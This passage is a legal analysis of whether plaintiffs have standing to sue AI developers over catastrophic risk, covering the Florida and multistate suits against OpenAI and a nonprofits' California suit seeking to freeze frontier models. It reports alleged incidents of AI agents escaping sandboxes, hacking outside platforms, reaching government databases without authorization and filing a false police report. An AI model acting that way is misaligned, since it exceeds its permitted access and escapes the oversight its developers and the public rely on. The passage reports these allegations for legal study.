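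In 2013 the *Clapper* majority demanded harm that was "certainly impending". SCOTUSblog's *Susan B. Anthony List, Clapper footnote 5* describes the resulting confusion over whether the older, looser "substantial risk" test had survived. A year later, in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus*, all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that a plaintiff may rely on a future injury if it is "certainly impending" or there is a "substantial risk" that it will occur, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's newsletter, *Supreme Court Update*.

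An AI plaintiff would rely on the second half of that sentence, which must cover something less than near certainty. The facts of the case help her less, because the substantial risk there was that something would happen again. The plaintiff organization wanted to publish a political advertisement that had already drawn a complaint under an Ohio law against false statements about candidates. According to Justia, the Court relied on this history of enforcement and on the fact that anybody could file another complaint. The justices did not say how large a risk has to be when the event has never happened.

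In a footnote in *Massachusetts*, the majority quoted an appeals court's view that the more drastic an injury is, the smaller the increase in its probability that a plaintiff has to show. The majority also wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm from climate change, "though remote, is nevertheless real". If courts applied that sliding scale, even a very small probability of human extinction would justify a suit. But the footnote quotes lower courts, in a case where the plaintiff had evidence of harm that had already begun, and *Clapper*'s test does not vary with the severity of the harm.

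### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one AI developer adds 1 in 1,000 to each person's chance of death. That is 200 times the lower figure in the methyl bromide case, and the harm is death instead of a nonfatal cancer. If a court stops this developer and its rivals restore nine tenths of the risk by doing the same work, the injunction still removes a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 20 times that lower figure. The rivals would have to restore 99.5 percent of the risk before the benefit fell to the methyl bromide figure of 1 in 200,000.

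A court might still refuse. In the methyl bromide case, both sides relied on the same quantitative model, and their estimates differed by a factor of less than two. The figure of 0.1 percentage points, by contrast, could only be an expert's judgment, with no past catastrophe to check it against. Such an estimate might fail even NRDC's generous test, which requires a "scientifically demonstrable" increase in risk.

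The AI risk also differs in that the deaths would all happen together. If half a million people each run a separate 1 in 200,000 chance of cancer, the chance that at least one of them gets it is about nine in ten, so a judge can say that the rule will almost certainly injure somebody in the group. In the AI example the expected toll is much higher, at 500 deaths per half million people, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies. Adding members does not change this, so an organization that represented the entire human race would still have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing any member harmed.

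The plaintiff can answer that standing depends on her own injury. Her risk is 200 times larger than the one Randolph accepted, and the fact that her neighbors would die with her does not make it smaller. This is a good answer if the added risk is itself the injury. If the injury is her death, she has to show a substantial risk of it, and a judge may not consider 1 in 1,000 substantial.

### Whether an order would help

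The same choice affects redressability. If the injury is the added risk, an order that removes a tenth of the risk cures a tenth of the injury. The majority in *Massachusetts* accepted a partial cure. American transportation produced more than 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. Although China and India were expected to emit more, the majority reasoned that reducing those American emissions would slow the growth of global emissions "no matter what happens elsewhere".

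If the injury is the final loss, small reductions count for much less. Roberts summarized the majority's view as "Every little bit helps, so Massachusetts can sue over any little bit." He insisted that the order had to be likely to save the land itself, and he calculated that rules for new cars would affect only a fraction of 4 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions.

Competition between AI developers also makes the plaintiff's case harder. If one developer stops, its competitors may hire its staff and serve its customers, whereas drivers elsewhere do not usually emit more when one country's cars emit less. The worked example assumes that competitors would restore nine tenths of the risk, but a plaintiff would need evidence about how companies would behave to support whatever share she claimed. She would also have no procedural right to relax the test.

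*Juliana v. United States* (2020) shows that plaintiffs can establish a personal injury and still lose. Twenty-one young people sued the federal government over policies that promoted fossil fuels and asked for an order requiring it to prepare a plan to phase out emissions. A Ninth Circuit panel rejected the government's argument that climate change affects everyone and so injures no one in particular. It found that at least some of the plaintiffs had personal injuries. One said that a lack of water had forced her to leave her home, and another had fled floods more than once. But two of the three judges ordered the case dismissed. They doubted that the order would do enough about climate change, and they held that even if it would, a court had no power to supervise such a plan because it would involve policy decisions that belong to Congress and the President. The third judge, Josephine Staton,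 dissented, comparing the government to one that shuts down its defenses while an asteroid approaches.

The ruling on injury only partly helps AI plaintiffs, because drought and floods had already affected the young people in *Juliana*. The ruling on remedies is harder to avoid. A suit against a company could seek something narrower than a national energy plan, such as an order not to release one model until it passes certain tests. A judge could supervise that order, but it would leave most of the danger in place. An order that made a large difference would cover every developer and every future model, which would make it much more like the plan in *Juliana*.

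Plaintiffs sometimes get around this difficulty by suing over a smaller harm that the same court order would cure. In 1978 the Supreme Court let people challenge a law that capped what nuclear power companies would have to pay after an accident. As Justia recounts, they had standing because the plants would cause environmental and aesthetic harm, and the evidence indicated that the companies would not build the plants without the cap. They did not have to prove that a meltdown was likely. Someone who lives beside a noisy data center might try the same approach against an AI developer, but a judge could order better soundproofing without restricting the dangerous work.

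### People whom AI has already harmed

A person or company that an AI system has already injured does not have to show that further harm is imminent to seek damages, but does to seek an order governing future conduct. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), Adolph Lyons alleged that police officers had stopped him for a traffic violation and choked him until he lost consciousness. He sued for damages and for an order restricting chokeholds. The Supreme Court held that he could seek damages but not the order, because one past choking did not show a real and immediate threat that the police would choke him again. Justia states the general rule that a past injury is not enough for standing to seek relief against future harm.

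If an AI agent deleted a hospital's records, the hospital would be in much the same position. It could sue the developer for its losses, call witnesses, and demand documents about what had gone wrong. But to win an order about the developer's next model, it would have to show that it was likely to suffer such a loss again. The more the developer had fixed after the first incident, the harder that would be.

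## Suits by states and in state courts, and what Congress could authorize

A hospital that cannot get such an order from a federal judge might get one from a state judge. Article III limits only the federal courts, and state courts get their powers from state constitutions and laws. In *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), Arizona taxpayers and a teachers' association had convinced Arizona's highest court that the state was leasing mineral land on unlawful terms. Justice Anthony Kennedy thought they would have lacked standing in a federal trial court. But the Supreme Court accepted that state courts need not apply the federal standing test, even when they decide a question of federal law. It reviewed the ruling because the mining companies that had lost were now the injured party. An AI developer that lost in state court could likewise take a federal defense to the Supreme Court, even though the plaintiffs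 could not have sued in federal court.

Many state courts choose to borrow parts of the federal test. California's constitution has no "case or controversy" clause, and its courts look mainly to the statute under which the plaintiff sues.

A state has an even easier time when it enforces its own law. An attorney general who sues over a forbidden business practice does not have to be its victim, just as a prosecutor does not have to be the victim of a robbery, because the legislature has given that office the job of asserting the public's interest. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI addresses this in only one paragraph, which states that the office may enforce Florida's consumer law "in the public interest" and has determined that the suit serves that interest. State enforcement also partly answers Burger's objection, because he told the reservists to rely on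 elections and Floridians elect their attorney general.

### Florida v. OpenAI

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman personally on June 1, 2026, in the circuit court of Highlands County. He relied on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act and on common law, including public nuisance. He alleged that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable when it was neither, and that the product had aided mass shooters, encouraged suicides and collected children's data without parental oversight. In a news release, he asked for damages on behalf of Floridians and an end to these practices.

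On September 28, Uthmeier extended the suit to AI development by requesting a temporary injunction, an order that lasts while a case is pending. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wanted the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. He also wanted minors in Florida kept off ChatGPT and changes to the chatbot's humanlike manner, including its use of the first person. His new evidence concerned AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, and included a breach of the AI company Hugging Face, an attack on the coding service RubyGems, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's access to an Australian Medicare statistics portal.

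Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such an order, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." This is overstated, because an executive who wants the whole industry to slow down has not agreed to an order against his company alone. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that policies should apply to the entire industry, "not just one company", according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). He added that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) dates that pause from September 20 to October 1, so it began before Florida's motion and has ended.

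Uthmeier will find it harder to connect this order to the violations he alleges. A company can stop deceiving consumers without stopping its research, so he probably needs the nuisance claim or a broad reading of "unfair" to justify a limit on new models. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

### Eight more states

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own state: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, lists the complaints and puts the number of injury and state suits against the company at around 80. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging It Misled the Public About ChatGPT's Safety* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the attorneys general coordinated their suits and allege that OpenAI concealed ChatGPT's risks to public safety.

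The states mainly allege that ChatGPT coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others, and they seek financial penalties. According to Claims Journal, they also want an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Read literally, the order would ban OpenAI from developing such models, since no developer can yet ensure that alignment. As far as is known, no court has ruled on any of these requests.

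Florida and the eight states are relying on past harms to seek an order against future ones. A private plaintiff in federal court could not do this, because the fact that Adolph Lyons had been choked did not entitle him to an order against future chokeholds. In a state's own enforcement action, whether a court can issue such an order depends on the state's statutes and its courts' rules about injunctions.

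### The nonprofits' suit in San Francisco

*Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* is the suit that deals most directly with catastrophe. The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI filed it in San Francisco Superior Court on November 12. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They asked the judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

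Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits object to. Two are forms of development: recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the pursuit of artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. The other three are deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, systems that hack other people's computers, and systems that can escape their developers' control.

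Hunt lost partly because he alleged only harms that "could" or "may" happen. The nonprofits' suit starts with past incidents. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that hundreds of AI agents escaped their protected environments at OpenAI in July and hacked an outside platform, and that the company took days to notice. It also alleges that agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, gained unauthorized access to an Australian government healthcare database, sent the Philadelphia police a false report, and got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

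Then they quote the defendants' leaders. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. A paper from Google DeepMind discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Two days before the suit was filed, Anthropic told prospective investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

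These statements make it awkward for the companies to call the danger speculative, as OpenAI did when it tried to exclude Stuart Russell's testimony. They are weaker evidence that the danger is near. Several are more than ten years old, and Amodei's figure covers every way AI could go badly and has no date. Companies also write the risk section of a securities filing to protect themselves, so they tend to list every possible risk. The incidents are better evidence, but they injured other people, and a judge would still have to infer a threat to humanity's survival from events like the hacking of a library.

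No California statute forbids building a superintelligence, so the nonprofits argue that the companies' practices create a public nuisance. California normally lets a private person sue over a public nuisance only if it is "specially injurious" to him, an old rule that resembles the bar on generalized grievances. The nonprofits may avoid that rule by suing over the nuisance under the UCL, but the UCL has its own standing requirement.

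### Lost money or property

Until 2004, anyone could sue under the UCL on behalf of the general public, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. California voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "suffered injury in fact" and "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. Public officials are exempt from this requirement. Fear of extinction is not itself a loss of money or property. According to ABC News, the nonprofits say they diverted resources from planned work to deal with the harms that the companies' models threaten.

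The California Supreme Court accepted that theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). The association, which represents doctors, objected to an Aetna policy that it said punished them for referring patients outside the insurer's network. Its staff spent an estimated 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy. The court unanimously held that this staff time could count as lost money or property, since the association had paid for it and could have used it for something else. But the spending must serve a genuine, existing mission of the organization and be separate from the cost of preparing or bringing the lawsuit.

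A year later, in *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, the US Supreme Court rejected much the same argument. The medical associations had relied on *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), in which a fair-housing group sued a landlord whose employees had lied about which apartments were available. Justice Kavanaugh called *Havens* an unusual case and confined it to its facts. The lies had directly damaged the group's counseling service, much as a manufacturer's defective goods damage a shop that sells them. Under this rule, the four nonprofits would probably lack standing in federal court unless an AI agent had, for example, broken into their computers.

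The companies can argue that the federal rule carries over to California, because Proposition 64 took the phrase "injury in fact" from federal law and its stated purpose mentions standing under the US Constitution. If the federal meaning has narrowed, the UCL's may have narrowed too. But the California Supreme Court has final authority over what a California statute means, and a San Francisco trial judge must follow that court's 2023 decision until the court changes it.

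The remaining dispute is factual, and the companies will ask what work the nonprofits gave up and when. The Alliance for Secure AI may have the most trouble answering, since its name suggests that it already planned to warn about AI. Public Citizen, a general consumer group, can more easily point to other projects.

In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), the California Supreme Court confirmed that a private person who meets the UCL's requirements may seek an injunction whose main purpose is to protect the general public from future violations. In federal court, that kind of request counts against a plaintiff under Scalia's definition of a generalized grievance.

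### Removal to federal court

Companies often prefer federal court, and a federal statute lets a defendant move, or "remove", a case from state court if the plaintiff could have filed it in federal court. This usually requires either a claim that arises under federal law or a dispute worth more than $75,000 between citizens of different states. A state is not a citizen of any state, so a defendant cannot use the second ground when a state is the plaintiff. The second ground is also unavailable when the plaintiff has sued in a defendant's home state and served that defendant.

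OpenAI therefore needed a federal question to remove Florida's case. It pointed out that Uthmeier had accused it of violating the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, as WQCS reported in *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). Florida answered on July 10 that it had mentioned the act only to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair under Florida law, and that its complaint expressly disclaimed any federal claim. The state called OpenAI's position "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

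In September the federal court sent the case back to state court. As Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026), the judge found no jurisdiction over state consumer claims that borrow a federal standard. She also rejected "complete preemption", the doctrine that a few federal statutes cover their subject so fully that a state claim within it becomes a federal one. She did not base the decision on standing. The case had been in federal court for most of the summer, and Florida filed its motion on new models later in September.

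The San Francisco suit looks at least as hard to remove to federal court. OpenAI has its headquarters in the city, so the companies cannot remove the case based on citizenship once the nonprofits have served OpenAI. The nonprofits are suing under a California statute, and in *City of Oakland v. BP* (2020) the Ninth Circuit held that a state-law nuisance suit over climate change did not arise under federal law just because it touched on national and international policy. The companies have 30 days from service to seek removal, so the deadline may not have passed by early December.

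Even a successful removal might not help the AI companies. Hunt had filed in federal court himself, so the judge dismissed his complaint. But if a defendant has removed a case and the federal court lacks jurisdiction, the statute requires that the case "shall be remanded", or sent back to state court. In *Collier v. SP Plus* (2018), a parking company removed a suit over card details printed on its receipts, then asked for dismissal because the plaintiffs had no injury. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ordered the case back to state court because the party that brings a case into federal court has to show that it belongs there. To keep the nonprofits' suit in federal court, the AI companies would have to argue that the nonprofits have standing, the opposite of what OpenAI argued against Hunt.

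### A state judge and national policy

If the San Francisco judge granted the full request, one state trial court would stop five of the world's leading AI developers, with effects in every country where people use their products. Existing law answers part of the objection that such an order would reach too far. State courts often issue orders with effects elsewhere, and in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that pork came from other states. The case for local authority is stronger here because much of the conduct takes place in California.

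The doubt about judges' competence is harder to answer. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states had asked a federal judge to cap five power companies' greenhouse gas emissions. The Supreme Court turned them down because Congress had given that job to the EPA, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg noted that an agency, unlike a judge, can commission studies and consult the public. The decision does not block the nonprofits, because it concerned nuisance claims under federal law and no federal agency has a comparable power over AI, but Ginsburg's comparison still applies to them. California's courts have also declined some UCL suits for similar reasons. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a state appeals court refused to decide whether a way of paying for health care was unfair because doing so would draw judges into complex economic policy.

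The nonprofits reply that the alternative to regulation by a judge is no regulation. Congress has not regulated the technology, and President Trump has encouraged the companies to police themselves. They write that "[n]o other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. When federal law doesn't address an issue, state law governs, and Congress can override state law if it dislikes the result. This is a good reply to the charge that a state judge lacks authority, but it does less to show that a judge could write a sensible order, such as one that separates a dangerous new model from a routine update of an old one.

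Different courts could also issue conflicting orders. OpenAI could face one definition of adequate safeguards in Florida and others in Iowa or Arizona. Bot Mutiny, citing CBS News, reported a further suit alleging that four AI companies illegally agreed to slow down. A company could therefore face claims in different courts that it moved too fast and that it conspired to slow down.

### What Congress could authorize

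Congress could require a license for advanced models and leave enforcement to a federal agency, which would not have to show that any private person had been injured. Congress could also abolish the state suits. If it wanted private citizens to enforce its law in federal court, they would still need a concrete injury under *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), even if the statute gave them a right to sue.

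TransUnion, a credit bureau, flagged consumers as possible terrorists or drug traffickers because their names resembled names on a government list. A class of 8,185 people sued under a federal statute that entitles consumers to damages. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to businesses could sue for that error. The false alerts about the other 6,332 had stayed in TransUnion's files. Congress had given these people a right, and a jury had found that TransUnion violated it, but Kavanaugh wrote, "No concrete harm, no standing." A harm is concrete if it closely resembles one that American courts have traditionally recognized.

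Kavanaugh illustrated the limit with a factory in Maine that breaks an environmental law. A neighbor whose land it pollutes can sue, but a person in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress says that anyone may. The example fits AI poorly because a system that escaped human control could kill people in Hawaii as easily as in Maine. He also wrote that exposure to a risk does not by itself support a claim for damages, but can support a request for an order to prevent the harm if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". A statute that paid every American $1,000 whenever a developer trained an unlicensed model would therefore almost certainly fail. A right to seek an injunction might survive, but each plaintiff would still have to show an imminent and substantial risk. Congress could help by making findings about how unlicensed training endangers people, and judges would give those findings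 weight without being bound by them.

A right to information would be more likely to survive a standing challenge. Congress could require developers to publish their safety tests and let people sue for missing results, as the voters in *Akins* did over campaign finance records. After *TransUnion*, a plaintiff would have to explain how lacking the information harmed her. A hospital deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its records could do that easily. But the hospital would win only the documents, and the developer could continue training.

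Congress could also create a procedural right like the one Massachusetts had against the EPA. A statute could require an agency to review every advanced model before training began and let affected people sue if it skipped the review. A plaintiff would not have to prove that the review would stop the model, or that disaster was near. A judge who accepted Scalia's point that people with burnt arms each suffer their own injury should find her interest in staying alive personal enough, even though she does not live beside the source of the danger like the dam's neighbor in his other example. If she won, the agency would have to conduct the review, but it could then approve the same model.

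Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting in *TransUnion* with the Court's three liberals, wrote in a footnote that the company's victory might be "pyrrhic" because state courts could still hear the claims that federal courts now had to refuse. Congress could therefore create a federal right against AI developers and let state courts enforce it under their own standing rules. A developer could remove such a case to federal court because it arose under federal law, but a federal judge who found that the plaintiff lacked standing would have to send it back.
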